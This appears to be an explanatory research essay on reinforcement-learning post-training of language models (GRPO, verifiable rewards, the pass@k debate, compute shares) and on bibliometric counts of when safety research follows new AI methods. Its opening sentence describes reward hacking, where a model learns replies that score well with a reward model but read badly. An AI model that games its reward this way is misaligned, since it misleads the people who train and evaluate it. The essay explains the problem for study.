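A reward model only approximates what people like, and a language model can learn replies that score well and read badly, which is one form of reward hacking. Training therefore usually penalises moving far from the original model. Clay, Gollapudi and colleagues (2026), in *Demystifying Reinforcement Learning Post-Training of Language Models*, write the quantity to maximise as

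$$\mathbb{E}\left[\tfrac{1}{c}\,r(x,y)\right] - D_{\mathrm{KL}}(\pi \,\|\, \pi_{\mathrm{ref}})$$

Here *r* is the reward for reply *y* to prompt *x*, π is the model in training and π_ref is the original model. The last term measures how far apart the two models' probabilities are, and a smaller *c* gives the reward more weight. The best solution multiplies each reply's original probability by *e*^(*r*/*c*) and rescales the results to add up to 1.

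Suppose the original model gives a good reply, with a reward of 1, 10% of the time and a bad reply, with a reward of 0, 90% of the time. If *c* is 0.5, the good reply's probability rises to 45%. If *c* is 0.25, it rises to 86%. But a reply with an original probability of zero stays at zero, however high its reward.

### RL with verifiable rewards and DeepSeek-R1

Comparisons take people's time, and reward models make mistakes. In mathematics and programming, a program can check the result instead. *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* (Yue, Chen and colleagues, 2025) describes a reward of 1 if the final answer is exactly right and 0 otherwise. For code, the check is whether it passes a set of tests.

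In September 2024 OpenAI introduced o1, which used RL of this general kind, but published few details. In January 2025 the Chinese company DeepSeek released a comparable model, R1, along with its weights and a description of the method. DeepSeek had first made a version called R1-Zero by applying RL directly to a pretrained model, without worked solutions to imitate. During training, R1-Zero's single-try success rate on the 2024 AIME, an American mathematics contest, rose from 15.6% to 71.0%. Its answers were hard to read and mixed languages, so DeepSeek began R1's training with a small set of readable examples.

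DeepSeek's algorithm is called group relative policy optimization (GRPO). The model writes a group of answers to the same question, and GRPO compares each reward with the others in the group. The advantage of answer *i* is its reward minus the group's mean, divided by the group's standard deviation:

$$A_i = \frac{r_i - \text{mean}(r)}{\text{std}(r)}$$

Suppose that the model writes four answers and only the first is right. The rewards are 1, 0, 0 and 0, with a mean of 0.25. The standard deviation is

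$$\sqrt{\frac{0.75^2 + 3 \times 0.25^2}{4}} \approx 0.433$$

The right answer has an advantage of 0.75/0.433, or 1.73, and each wrong one has −0.25/0.433, or −0.58.

| Right answers out of four | Mean | Standard deviation | Advantage if right | Advantage if wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 | – | 0 |
| 1 | 0.25 | 0.43 | 1.73 | −0.58 |
| 2 | 0.50 | 0.50 | 1.00 | −1.00 |
| 3 | 0.75 | 0.43 | 0.58 | −1.73 |
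| 4 | 1 | 0 | 0 | – |

Training makes every token in an answer more likely if the answer's advantage is positive and less likely if it is negative. A rare success on a hard question has a larger effect than a routine success on an easy one. When all the answers to a question receive the same reward, every advantage is zero. Cai, Fang and colleagues (2026) point out in *Curriculum Reinforcement Learning Can Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* that the model then learns nothing from the questions it most needs to learn.

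The older algorithm, PPO, trains a second network to predict the reward. GRPO uses the group's mean for this purpose, which is cheaper.

Neither the reward nor the advantage depends on the reasoning that led to the answer. Wen, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards Implicitly Incentivizes Correct Reasoning in Base LLMs*, prove that training still reinforces sound reasoning on average if it reaches the right answer more often than flawed reasoning does. For example, if half the answers come from sound reasoning and are right 90% of the time, and the other half come from flawed reasoning and are right 30% of the time, the mean reward is 0.6 and the standard deviation is 0.49. The average advantage is then 0.61 for sound reasoning and −0.61 for flawed reasoning. The proof assumes large groups, and training can still reinforce an individual flawed argument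 that happens to reach the right answer.

The method also needs tasks with answers a program can check. *Escaping the Verifier* (2025) names this as its fundamental limit.

### Whether this training creates new abilities

DeepSeek's results raised the hope that language models could discover new ways to reason, as AlphaGo had discovered new moves. Yue and colleagues doubted this and tested it with a measure called pass@k. If a model solves a problem with probability *p* on each try, the chance that at least one of *k* tries succeeds is

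$$\text{pass@}k = 1 - (1-p)^k$$

A model might solve each of two problems 5% of the time before RL, and afterwards solve the first 90% of the time but never the second. Its average success rate on one try would rise from 5% to 45%. But given 256 tries, the original model would almost certainly solve both problems, while the trained one would solve only the first.

Yue and colleagues found this pattern in mathematics, programming and questions about images. The trained models solved more problems when each model had one try, but the original "base" models overtook them when *k* reached the tens or hundreds. On a mathematics test called Minerva, a base model with 32 billion parameters led its trained version by about 9 percentage points at 128 tries. On the AIME, the base model could solve nearly every problem that the trained model could. Yue and colleagues concluded that RL makes a model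 find its existing solutions more reliably. Distillation, in which a model imitates a stronger model's solutions, did extend what a model could solve.

Wen and colleagues replied that pass@k gives credit for lucky guesses. AIME answers are whole numbers from 0 to 999, so 256 random guesses would include the right one about 23% of the time. When Wen and colleagues counted a correct answer only if a second language model judged its reasoning correct too, a trained 32-billion-parameter model beat its base model at every *k* up to 1,024. The judge was derived from DeepSeek-R1 and may have favored reasoning in R1's style, though Wen and colleagues checked its verdicts by hand. Guessing cannot be the whole explanation, because Yue and colleagues read the base model's answers to 25 school problems that it rarely solved and found at least one sound solution for 24 of them. They saw the same pattern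 in programming, where a guess is very unlikely to pass all the tests.

Chen, Zheng and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding Diversity Collapse in RLVR via the Lens of Overtraining*, accept that pass@256 falls but dispute what it means. RL usually samples about eight answers per problem. If one in eight is right, the chance of failing 256 times in a row is (7/8)²⁵⁶, or about one in 700 trillion. More training on that problem cannot improve pass@256, but it makes the model's answers less varied, which can stop it from finding other solutions. When they trained a 7-billion-parameter model for 20 passes through the data, the last 15 passes raised its one-try score on two hard tests only from 37.3% to 37.7%, while its pass@256 fell from 75.2% to 70.6%.

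During this training, some problems that the base model had failed 256 times became solvable, while a larger number of other problems stopped being solvable. The newly solvable problems are weaker evidence of new ability than they seem, because the base model could probably already solve some of them occasionally. A problem that it solves 0.2% of the time has a 60% chance of yielding no success in 256 tries.

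### Where RL can go beyond the base model

GRPO can only reinforce a success that the model has produced. Clay and colleagues tested this by rewarding models for writing an exact film quotation about a box of chocolates. A model that wrote it about 3.5% of the time at first made little progress for 40 steps, then learned to write it reliably. A smaller model that started at about 0.5% never did. When they replaced the all-or-nothing reward with one that rose as the text came closer to the quotation, RL could teach even behaviour that a model almost never produced at first. They report the same for a mathematics problem, with partial credit for any of five intermediate results. But writing that reward required knowing the solution, so the method is partly a form of teaching.

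The same question arises when a problem requires combining skills. Qu (2026), in *Primitives and Paths*, describes an experiment by Yuan and colleagues in which a model first learned two functions, *f* and *g*, separately. RL then taught it to calculate *f*(*g*(*x*)), which it had not seen before. In *Select and Improve* (2026), by contrast, RL extended chains of two calculations to chains of three to five only when the model had already seen examples with two. Without those examples it did not improve at all, although it could do each calculation on its own. *OMEGA* (2025) also reports that models trained on two mathematical skills separately usually failed when a problem needed both.

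According to Qu, the outcome depends on the base model. If the model sometimes produces a complete solution, RL can make that solution common. If it has the separate skills but never combines them during training, it gets no reward to learn from. In Qu's tests on three small models, a modest number of worked examples combining the skills was enough for RL to start working. The tests used artificial tasks, but the results agree with the top row of the GRPO table and could explain why Yuan and colleagues' result conflicts with *Select and Improve*.

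Cai and colleagues applied the same idea to contest mathematics. In each of three rounds, they picked 10 problems that a model solved only after slightly more than 32 tries and 10 that were slightly too hard for it to solve in 256. They trained the model to imitate a teacher's solutions to these problems, then applied RL. Across five models, pass@256 ended 9.8 percentage points above the base models' level, while ordinary RL left it 0.5 points below. Because the gain came from teaching and RL together, it doesn't contradict Yue and colleagues' finding about RL alone. *On the Interplay of Pre-Training, Mid-Training, and RL on Reasoning Language Models* (2025), a controlled study from Carnegie Mellon University, likewise found that adding a training stage before RL worked better than using the same amount of computing for RL alone.

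The two sides are also closer than they sound, because greater reliability can produce a new ability. *New Skills or Sharper Primitives?* (2026) makes this argument about long chains of reasoning, where every step has to be right. If a model gets each step right 80% of the time, it completes 50 steps with probability 0.8⁵⁰, or about one in 70,000, and would almost certainly fail in 256 tries. At 95% per step, the probability is 0.95⁵⁰, or 7.7%, and the model would almost certainly succeed at least once in 256 tries. It can then solve a problem that was practically impossible for it before, without having learned any new kind of step.

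Studies of the networks' internal workings have not settled the matter. In *RLVR Sharpens the Pencil, Not the Mind*, Bangera and Gupta (2026) inserted arithmetic mistakes into the solutions of a model with 1 billion parameters and trained simple classifiers to detect them from the network's internal values. The classifiers did about equally well at all 13 stages of RL, so the model's internal representation of these mistakes had hardly changed. The model's pass@256 rose from 94.5% to 96.9%, a difference of only three problems out of 128. By contrast, *Mechanistically Interpreting the Role of Sample Difficulty in RLVR for LLMs* (2026) reports 13 internal features linked to reasoning that were absent early in RL and present at the end. This does not prove that RL built the features from nothing, because a feature can also be inactive when the behaviour it goes with is rare.

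Many of these experiments use Alibaba's Qwen models, which respond unusually to RL. Clay and colleagues cite work in which random rewards improved Qwen models' mathematics scores but not those of other models. Their explanation is that a model's most common answers receive the most random rewards, so a correct answer that is already common becomes more common.

The public evidence favors Yue and colleagues in the usual case, where a small or medium-sized model is rewarded only for its final answer. It does not show that RL can never add abilities, since partial credit, well-chosen problems and more reliable steps can all extend what a model can do. There is also little evidence about the largest systems, and Wen and colleagues note that most studies stop at 32 billion parameters because of the cost. *How persistent is the inference cost burden*, published by Epoch AI, a research organisation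 that tracks AI trends, argues that scaling up RL does make new tasks possible but warns that the data on this are limited.

### How much computing goes to RL

DeepSeek is one of the few developers to have published compute figures. *The Art of Scaling Reinforcement Learning Compute for LLMs* (Khatri, Madaan and colleagues, 2025) reports that RL for R1-Zero took 100,000 GPU hours, or 3.75% of what pretraining took. That puts pretraining at about 2.7 million GPU hours.

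RL's share of training compute at other companies has probably grown since. Khatri and colleagues cite a more than tenfold increase in RL compute between OpenAI's o1 and o3, and a similar jump between xAI's Grok 3 and Grok 4. These increases don't show what share RL reached. If a company started with RL compute at 3.75% of pretraining, as in R1-Zero, and increased it tenfold with the same pretraining, RL would reach 37.5% of pretraining, or 27% of the two combined. But o1 may have started at a different percentage.

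GPT-5 gives indirect evidence of RL's importance. Epoch AI's *Why GPT-5 used less training compute than GPT-4.5 but GPT-6 probably won't* attributes GPT-5's smaller final training run to OpenAI's focus on post-training (everything after pretraining, including RL). In the industry newsletter article *RL Environments and RL for Science*, Kourabi and Patel (2026) go further and credit RL with the major gains of the preceding months.

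Any such share also depends on whether it is measured in chip time or in calculations. Much of the time in RL goes to generating answers, which uses chips less efficiently than pretraining does. Epoch AI's *R and D vs training compute* assumes that chips reach 15–35% of their top speed in pretraining and 5–20% in RL. At the midpoints, an hour of RL does half as much arithmetic as an hour of pretraining, so if RL takes up 10% of a company's chip time, it accounts for only about 5% of the company's calculations.

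More RL brings diminishing returns. Khatri and colleagues spent over 400,000 GPU-hours measuring them, mostly on a model with 8 billion parameters, and fitted this curve to the success rate *R* after an amount of computing *C*:

$$R - R_0 = (A - R_0) \times \frac{1}{1 + (C_{\text{mid}}/C)^B}$$

*R*₀ is the success rate at the start, *A* is the ceiling, *C*_mid is the amount of computing needed for half the possible gain, and *B* sets how steep the curve is. For example, using invented values, a model that starts at 30% with a ceiling of 60% and a *B* of 1 reaches 45% at *C*_mid, 54% with four times as much computing and 58% with sixteen times as much. In one real case, using more precise arithmetic in the network's last layer raised the ceiling from 52% to 61%.

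The best division between pretraining and RL also changes with the training budget. *Understanding Reasoning from Pretraining to Post-Training* (2026) found that, for a model with 20 million parameters, the best share for RL rose from 5% to 32% as the budget grew. That model is thousands of times smaller than GPT-3, so the percentages are a poor guide to commercial systems. But the reason for the increase may also apply to larger models. RL can achieve little until pretraining has made the model reasonably good, and after that, further pretraining brings smaller and smaller improvements.

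### Language models in paper titles

The arrival of language models is visible in the titles of papers at the AAAI conference. Senator searched them for "Large Language Model" or "LLM" and found none before 2022.

| AAAI conference | Titles that name large language models |
|---|---|
| 2022 | 1 |
| 2023 | 2 |
| 2024 | 72 |
| 2025 | 264 |

He removed duplicates by hand and warns that the counts may be slightly off. He counted papers rather than their share of the total, but the conference would have had to grow more than a hundredfold in two years to explain the rise. The jump comes late partly because papers for the February 2023 meeting were submitted in August 2022, before ChatGPT was released. Language models did not appear in the titles of IAAI papers on deployed applications until 2025, when they were in four of nine.

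A wider count gives a similar result. The Emerging Technology Observatory (ETO) groups the world's research papers into nearly 86,000 clusters whose papers often cite each other. ETO's *Red-hot topics in AI research* identifies 39 clusters that are very large and growing very fast. Of these, 21 are about AI, led by one on large language models.

Neither count gives a figure for RL. Hao's count of arXiv abstracts does track RL's share, but it ends in 2018, before the growth that followed InstructGPT and R1. A new count would need a new list of terms, because a paper on R1's method may use the terms "GRPO", "verifiable rewards" or "post-training" without mentioning "reinforcement learning". A search for the terms in use in 2018 would miss such a paper and understate RL's growth. Thousands of other papers use a model such as ChatGPT without saying how its developer trained it. Whether to include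 them in RL's share depends on whether the count is meant to measure what researchers study or what they rely on.

### What laboratories do not publish

Public counts also depend on what companies choose to publish. DeepMind described AlphaGo's training in detail in a journal, but OpenAI did not do the same for o1. The wave of academic papers on verifiable rewards came after DeepSeek released R1. Someone counting papers would therefore date this kind of training to 2025, although OpenAI was using it by 2024. The delay could be longer for a method that no company describes.

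Secrecy affects what the literature covers as well as when results appear. Khatri and colleagues say that progress in RL now depends on large experiments that most academics cannot afford. Universities can still study smaller open models, so the published research covers models with 7 billion parameters in much more detail than the ones most people use. ETO still calls AI's research culture remarkably open but adds that parts of it may be starting to change.

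For recent years, paper counts are a better guide to public research than to how companies build their systems. Figures on computing use would measure companies' methods more directly, but most available figures are outsiders' estimates.

### Symbolic methods inside current systems

RL with verifiable rewards relies on symbolic programs. People write the rules for comparing a model's answer with the right one, and the tests that its code must pass. These rules are far easier to write than those of an expert system, because checking an answer usually takes much less knowledge than finding it.

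Language models also use symbolic programs while they work. To multiply two ten-digit numbers, for example, a model can write a line of code and have an ordinary interpreter run it. The interpreter calculates the product exactly, so this is more reliable than predicting the digits one at a time.

Researchers have revived search less fully. While developing R1, DeepSeek tried the kind of tree search that AlphaGo used, but its report lists this among its failed attempts. Text offers far more possible continuations than a Go board, and DeepSeek could not train a network that judged unfinished answers well enough. R1 instead writes out one long chain of reasoning, in which it may go back and try another approach.

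Mathematics with a proof checker suits search better, because the checker accepts or rejects every step. Lean is a programming language for writing mathematical statements and proofs, and a small program at its core checks each step. DeepMind's AlphaProof, announced in 2024, combines Lean with a language model and an RL method descended from AlphaGo Zero. The model proposes steps, a search explores them and Lean rejects those that do not follow. Successful proofs then become training data. At that year's International Mathematical Olympiad, AlphaProof solved three of the six problems. A second program, AlphaGeometry 2, solved a fourth, and their combined score would have earned a silver medal. People translated the problems into Lean for AlphaProof, and some solutions took up to three days, longer than contestants are allowed.

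Lean guarantees only that the formal statement has been proved, and that statement may differ from what its author meant. In Lean's natural numbers, for example, 2 − 3 equals 0, because there are no negative natural numbers. A theorem about subtraction can therefore be true in Lean and false in ordinary arithmetic if the translator picks the wrong kind of number. A person still has to read the statement, though not the whole proof.

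Symbolic methods have therefore returned, mostly for checking and calculation, while neural networks generate the ideas. Lean comes closest to the older ambition of writing knowledge down by hand, since volunteers have written a library of more than 100,000 theorems for it. They could do so because mathematics has exact definitions, unlike the common-sense knowledge that Cyc was meant to hold.

Keyword counts largely miss this return. A paper about a language model that runs code would match none of the terms that Cardon and colleagues used for symbolic AI, such as "expert system" or "logic programming", and Senator's table would count it as a paper on language models. Some researchers expect closer combinations of neural networks and symbolic methods. Senator cites a 2025 white paper on possible futures for AI research that includes "neuro-symbolic AI", which joins the two, among its six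 directions.

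## A count of which AI techniques safety papers discuss

AI safety research studies how AI systems could cause harm and how to prevent it. It usually examines a problem in one kind of system, such as how to interrupt a reinforcement learning agent, so some of the work may lose its relevance when researchers move to another method. In *AI Paradigms and AI Safety*, Hernández-Orallo, Martínez-Plumed and colleagues (2020) counted which methods safety papers discuss, and when. They concluded that safety researchers take up a method about five years after it becomes popular. That figure comes from methods whose popularity peaked by about 2000, and the first safety papers on deep learning appeared much sooner after it became popular.

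### Techniques and artefacts

Hernández-Orallo and colleagues separate two meanings of "paradigm" in AI. A technique is a way of building a system, such as a neural network or a set of logical rules. An artefact is a kind of system, defined by what it does and how it interacts with its surroundings. For example, a face recogniser is an "estimator" because it turns each input into an output, whichever technique it uses. An expert system is an "extractor", which searches a body of knowledge for an answer.

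A danger can depend on the technique or on the kind of artefact. For example, a classifier is hard to interpret if it is built from a deep network but easy to read if it is built from a small decision tree. With cars, the artefact has changed as well as the technique. In the 1980s and 1990s, engineers in Europe's Eureka Prometheus Project worked on driver assistance, such as collision avoidance, while later projects aimed at cars that drive themselves. A driving aid is an "extender", which adds to a person's abilities, and a self-driving car is an "agent", which perceives and acts by itself. Hernández-Orallo and colleagues suggest that some accidents happened because people treated an extender as an agent.

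*Surveying Safety-relevant AI Characteristics*, an earlier paper by Hernández-Orallo, Martínez-Plumed and two others of the same five researchers, gives examples from reinforcement learning. DeepMind's Atari program DQN has no model of the game, so it cannot work out in advance whether a move leads somewhere dangerous, as a program that plans with a model can try to do. The paper also notes that most safety research on reinforcement learning assumes that the system and its environment take turns. Results from this simpler case may not carry over to a robot, which has to act while the world keeps changing.

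### Sorting 111,000 documents

AI Topics is an online archive owned by AAAI, the association that runs the AAAI conference. Its software collects papers, news articles and blog posts about AI. Hernández-Orallo and colleagues gathered about 111,000 of its documents dated 1970 to 2017 and drew up three lists of categories.

| List | Categories | Examples |
|---|---|---|
| Techniques | 14 | Neural networks, reinforcement learning, planning, knowledge representation and reasoning |
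| Artefacts | 10 | Agent, estimator, extractor, extender, dialoguer (such as a chatbot), swarm |
| Safety issues | 22 | Adversarial attacks, interpretability, reliability and robustness, value alignment |

The techniques came mostly from earlier bibliometric studies, including the conference count by Martínez-Plumed and colleagues. Researchers from several disciplines each proposed a list of artefacts, then revised it over several rounds until they largely agreed. The safety issues came from surveys, blogs and events in the field.

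A program compared each category's search terms with the archive's tags for each document. A hypothetical paper tagged "perceptron", "classifier" and "robustness issues" would count under neural networks, estimators, and reliability and robustness. The safety issues have more than 100 search terms in all, and any document that matched at least one of them counted as a safety document.

| | All documents | Safety documents | Share |
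|---|---|---|---|
| Research | about 11,000 | about 1,500 | 14% |
| Other, mostly media | about 100,000 | about 19,000 | 19% |
| Total | about 111,000 | about 21,000 | 19% |

The media documents come mostly from the last two or three years of the period, so only the research documents can show a long-term trend. The "research" label is loose, covering the magazines New Scientist and MIT Technology Review as well as the AAAI conferences, AI Magazine and the AI section of arXiv. The list of research sources does not include the machine learning conferences NeurIPS and ICML.

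### Peaks in AI research and in safety research

Across all the research documents, knowledge representation and reasoning, the core of symbolic AI, made up almost half of the mentions of techniques in the 1980s. Systems of several interacting agents peaked around 2000, and general machine learning became prominent from 2005. Neural networks are a separate category, so the rise of general machine learning doesn't show when they became prominent.

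The safety documents show some of the same waves as AI research, but they come later and peak higher. Knowledge representation reached about 60% of technique mentions in the safety documents in the 1990s. Extractors reached more than 75% of artefact mentions there in the early 1990s, compared with about 50% in AI research a few years before. Hernández-Orallo and colleagues compare the dates of four peaks. The last column here is calculated from their wording, with "early" taken as years 0 to 3 of a decade, "mid" as 4 to 6 and "late" as 7 to 9.

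| Category | Peak in AI research | Peak in safety documents | Possible delay |
|---|---|---|---|
| Knowledge representation and reasoning | Mid-1980s | Early 1990s | 4–9 years |
| Extractors | Late 1980s | Early 1990s | 1–6 years |
| Planning and scheduling | Late 1990s | A few years later | A few years |
| Agents | Late 1990s | Early 2000s | 1–6 years |

The paper uses these peaks to infer a delay of roughly five years. It concludes that safety researchers react to a method only after it has been prominent for several years, and that they neglect methods that never become dominant. It says that people in other kinds of engineering more often consider safety from the start.

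### Why five years is a rough estimate

All four delays run in the same direction, which is some evidence that safety papers came later. But the four peaks are not independent. Expert systems count as extractors and depend on knowledge representation, so the first two rows largely describe the same wave, and the other two waves came at about the same time as each other.

The sample is small as well. If the 1,500 safety documents were spread evenly over 48 years, there would be 31 a year. For a technique with 60% of the mentions, and one mention per document, the usual 95% margin of error in a single year would be

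$$1.96 \times \sqrt{\frac{0.60 \times 0.40}{31}} \approx 0.17$$

or 17 percentage points. Hernández-Orallo and colleagues smoothed their curves with a moving average, which reduces this noise but also blurs the date of a peak. They acknowledge that the small sample may explain why the shares in the safety documents swing more widely.

Many of the 1,500 documents probably have little to do with safety, because the search terms cover ordinary faults such as "inconsistency", "reliability problems" and "concept drift" (a change over time in the data a program receives). This method classes 14% of the research documents as concerning safety. *How much of ML research is about AI safety?*, a study posted on the forum LessWrong, found only 0.3% at three machine learning conferences in 2019. It used a narrower definition and had a language model read each title and abstract. The two collections differ,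 but the definition probably accounts for most of the gap.

Keyword searches can catch many irrelevant papers. For *AI Safety for Everyone*, Gyevnar and Kasirzadeh (2025) searched two indexes for AI papers with words beginning "safe", "robust" or "align", and followed citations from 11 influential papers. They read the resulting 2,783 candidates and kept 383, or 14%, dropping those that were not mainly about AI, had no clear safety motive or applied only to one narrow domain. If the same fraction of the 1,500 documents were kept, about 200 would remain, or four a year. The true fraction could be quite different, since the two searches used different terms.

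Ordinary reliability work could also produce a delay, even if safety researchers weren't neglecting new methods. People discover many of a system's faults by using it, so papers about those faults come later than papers about the method. Papers on working expert systems, for example, kept appearing for several years after the topic had disappeared from AAAI's titles. Some of the safety documents of the early 1990s may report faults found through use. If so, the delay is real, but it reflects how long a method took to move from laboratory to use, not how long safety researchers took to notice it.

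The trend data end in 2017, when neural networks and reinforcement learning were still becoming more common. Neither had yet reached a peak to compare, so the five-year figure does not cover the methods behind today's systems.

### Which dangers go with which techniques

Hernández-Orallo and colleagues also counted how often each technique appeared alongside each safety issue in research documents from 2010 to 2018. Reliability and robustness was by far the most common issue and appeared with many techniques. Value alignment, the problem of giving a system goals that match what people want, appeared only with reinforcement learning. So did scalable supervision, which concerns how people can check a system's work when checking takes a lot of time or money. Adversarial attacks, in which someone alters an input to fool a system, appeared only with neural networks. The researchers found little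 on the safety of Bayesian or evolutionary methods.

Some of these links come from the terms used for each safety topic. The terms for scalable supervision include "sparse rewards", a phrase from reinforcement learning. Those for adversarial attacks include "adversarial examples", which became common through work on deep networks. Spammers attack naive Bayes filters in much the same way when they add innocent words to their messages, but a paper about this might not use the phrase "adversarial examples".

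Missing links are even weaker evidence. The 14 techniques and 22 issues make 308 possible pairs, so even if all 1,500 safety documents dated from these years and each named one technique and one issue, there would be an average of fewer than five documents per pair. The map shows no link between reinforcement learning and safe exploration, the problem of letting a system try new actions without causing damage. Hernández-Orallo and colleagues found this surprising and suspected that AI Topics might not cover the places where such work appears. They were probably right, because Gyevnar and Kasirzadeh found a cluster of papers on safe reinforcement learning, including many on exploration.

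The same review also found a cluster on robustness to noise and outliers in supervised learning, whose methods include support vector machines and random forests (large sets of decision trees). Older methods therefore get a fair amount of attention under a broad definition of safety, but very little under a narrow one.

Hernández-Orallo and colleagues say that how widely people use a system matters more for safety than how many researchers study its technique, and they do not claim that every technique deserves equal attention. They recommend that each safety paper state which techniques and artefacts it covers and which it leaves out. They suggest, for example, that the "confinement problem" of keeping a system inside set limits might also apply to chatbots, although researchers discussed it mainly for other artefacts in the documents surveyed.

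### First safety papers after a breakthrough

Peaks show when most of the work appeared, but the first papers are a better guide to whether anyone considered safety early on. In December 2013, about 14 months after the ImageNet result, Christian Szegedy and colleagues showed that changing a photograph too slightly for a person to notice could make deep networks, including AlexNet, misclassify it.

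The gap was longer for deep reinforcement learning. *Concrete Problems in AI Safety*, which discusses dangers such as unsafe exploration, appeared in June 2016, two and a half years after DeepMind's first Atari results. A paper on how to interrupt reinforcement learning agents safely came out the same year.

Safety researchers seem to have responded more quickly to reasoning models. *Bridging the Gap in the Responsible AI Divides* (Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh, 2026) covers 1,780 safety papers up to July 2025, ten months after OpenAI introduced o1. These already include work on chain-of-thought monitoring, which means checking the reasoning a model writes out before its answer.

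Gyevnar and Kasirzadeh's 2025 review treats reinforcement learning from human feedback as a safety method. If that is right, this is one case where safety researchers helped to create a leading technique. They did so in 2017, about five years before it became standard in chatbots.

These cases are hard to reconcile with the claim that researchers consider safety only after a method has been prominent for several years. But they are famous partly because they came early, and nobody has compiled a list of dangers that researchers noticed late. The gap also depends on the starting date chosen, and would be about 25 years for the 2013 paper if counted from LeCun's convolutional networks of the late 1980s.

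Research on a problem can also start early and build up slowly to a much later peak. Adversarial robustness had its first paper 14 months after the ImageNet result, and in the LessWrong count it was the largest area of safety research from 2020 to 2022, at least eight years after that result. The ranking is not very secure, because the count included only 105 safety papers of any kind in those three years.

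A fast response is not always useful, either. Hernández-Orallo and colleagues cite doubts about whether the attacks in many adversarial-example papers could happen outside a contrived test. They also point out that the usual approach treats each image separately. An attacker facing a system that processes video could use information from earlier frames to alter later ones.

### Counts of safety papers up to 2026

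Later counts cover the years when language models became dominant. The largest count of conference papers is in *Whose Safety?* (Silva and Oduro, 2026), which examined whether safety research deals with harm to Black people. Silva and Oduro used language models to sort 69,290 papers from ten conferences on machine learning, language and AI ethics. They deliberately defined safety narrowly, focusing on highly capable systems. This table shows their shares alongside those from the LessWrong count and Senator's count of AAAI titles that name large language models.

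| Year | Safety share, three machine learning conferences | Safety share, ten conferences | AAAI titles naming language models |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2020 | 0.7% | 0.5% | 0 |
| 2023 | 1.5% | 1.5% | 2 |
| 2024 | 4.2% | 4.0% | 72 |
| 2025 | 6.1% | 6.4% | 264 |
| 2026 | 8.3% | – | – |

The 2026 entry in the first column leaves out NeurIPS, which had not yet met. The first two columns agree closely, but they are not independent, because many of the papers are the same and both studies used models from the DeepSeek family. Safety papers and papers on language models jumped in the same year, with no sign of a five-year gap.

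Part of this match comes from how Silva and Oduro define safety research. They count an attack on a language model as safety but put an attack on a narrow image classifier under reliability. If a researcher who studies attacks switches from image classifiers to language models, her new papers add to the safety count even though her subject has hardly changed.

The total number of safety papers depends just as much on definitions. Silva and Oduro compared their labels with those of Roytburg and Miller, who had used a broader definition. Of 1,882 papers that Roytburg and Miller classed as safety, Silva and Oduro's first screening classed only 27% as safety, 31% as reliability and 32% as general machine learning. ETO's *How we define AI safety tools* points out that AI safety has no widely accepted standard for what belongs in the field.

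The topics of safety papers changed as their number grew. Work on understanding models fell from 56% of safety papers in 2020 to 33% in 2025, while work on attacking, testing and restricting models rose from 18% to 60%. Silva and Oduro link that rise to the arrival of chatbots. Agent foundations, the mathematical theory of idealised agents, fell from 17.6% to 0.6%. These percentages work out at six papers in 2020 and about eight in 2025, although Silva and Oduro say the topic "almost disappeared". As with logic papers, its share fell because the field grew while the number of papers on the topic stayed about the same.

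Much of the growth came from people outside the established safety groups. In the LessWrong count, five of the nine safety papers in 2019 were linked to a known safety organisation or funder, compared with 150 of 954 in 2026. Researchers who already work on language models can write about the models' dangers without first learning a new technique. This may be one reason safety papers kept pace, though the count doesn't test it.

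Broader collections show safety research growing more slowly than research on language models. ETO's *Still a drop in the bucket* estimates that researchers released about 45,000 safety-related articles from 2018 to 2023, roughly 2% of AI research, and that yearly output grew by 312%. ETO's *Announcing Updates to the Research Almanac* reports more than 130,000 articles on language models from 2019 to 2024 and growth of 886%. These totals count publications, so they cannot show which field moved first.

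Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh's 2026 study calls safety research "anticipatory" in comparison with AI ethics, which deals more with harms that have already happened. This doesn't contradict Hernández-Orallo and colleagues, because researchers can worry about the future and still study only the methods that are popular today. The words most typical of the safety papers in Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh's study concern reinforcement learning, adversarial attacks and robustness.

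### What a repeat would have to measure

Nobody appears to have measured the delay again. The newer studies sort safety papers by topic, risk or remedy, and none gives each technique's share of safety papers year by year. General counts of AI papers could supply the other half of the comparison. *Topical Phase Transitions in Artificial Intelligence Research* (2026), for example, covers about 80,800 papers at five conferences from 2017 to 2025. It finds a steep rise in work on language models and on diffusion models, which generate images, and steady growth in reinforcement learning. But without matching figures for safety papers, we can't tell whether safety research on diffusion models kept up.

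*Multi-Dimensional Knowledge Profiling with Large-Scale Literature Database and Hierarchical Retrieval* (2026) comes a little closer. It covers more than 100,000 conference papers from 2020 to 2025 and reports that papers on reasoning in language models and papers on preference alignment, which trains models to give the answers people prefer, each passed 200 a year by 2025. That again suggests little delay. However, companies also use preference alignment to make chatbots more useful, so not all the papers on it are about safety.

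A repeat would not have to wait for neural networks to peak. Let *a* be a technique's share of all AI papers in year *t*, and *s* its share of safety papers. The delay is the number of years *L* that makes the two curves fit best when one slides along the other, which means the *L* with the smallest average squared difference over the *n* years that overlap:

$$\frac{1}{n}\sum_{t}\left(s_{t+L} - a_t\right)^2$$

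Here is an invented technique that is still rising:

| Year | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Share of AI papers | 10% | 20% | 40% | 60% | 70% |
| Share of safety papers | 5% | 10% | 20% | 40% | 60% |

The average squared difference, computed in percentage points, is 205 with no delay, 0 with a one-year delay and 300 with a two-year delay, so the delay is one year. Hernández-Orallo and colleagues published their search terms and code, and the LessWrong study's paper lists and classifications are also public. Someone could use these to run the test on the years since 2017, after adding newer terms such as "large language model" to the 2020 lists.

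## Safety research agendas written for different kinds of system

How soon safety researchers follow a change of method matters mainly if different kinds of AI go wrong in different ways. José Hernández-Orallo, the first author of the count of safety papers, thinks they do. In the grant abstract *Paradigms of Artificial General Intelligence and Their Associated Risks* (Future of Life Institute, 2023), he writes that benefits and risks "materialise very differently" under different approaches to AI. The example of a single office task shows how far this is true.

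### Paying invoices, four ways

Suppose that a company wants a program to pay its suppliers' invoices (the company and all its figures are invented).

The symbolic version follows a rule to pay an invoice if the supplier is on the approved list and the amount matches a purchase order. If a supplier sends the same invoice twice, both copies match the order and the program pays twice, because nobody wrote a rule about duplicates. An accountant can find this gap by reading the rules and close it by adding one more. A computer can also search for such gaps by trying every combination of conditions, since 20 yes-or-no conditions have only 1,048,576 combinations. This gets harder as the number of rules grows, as DEC found.

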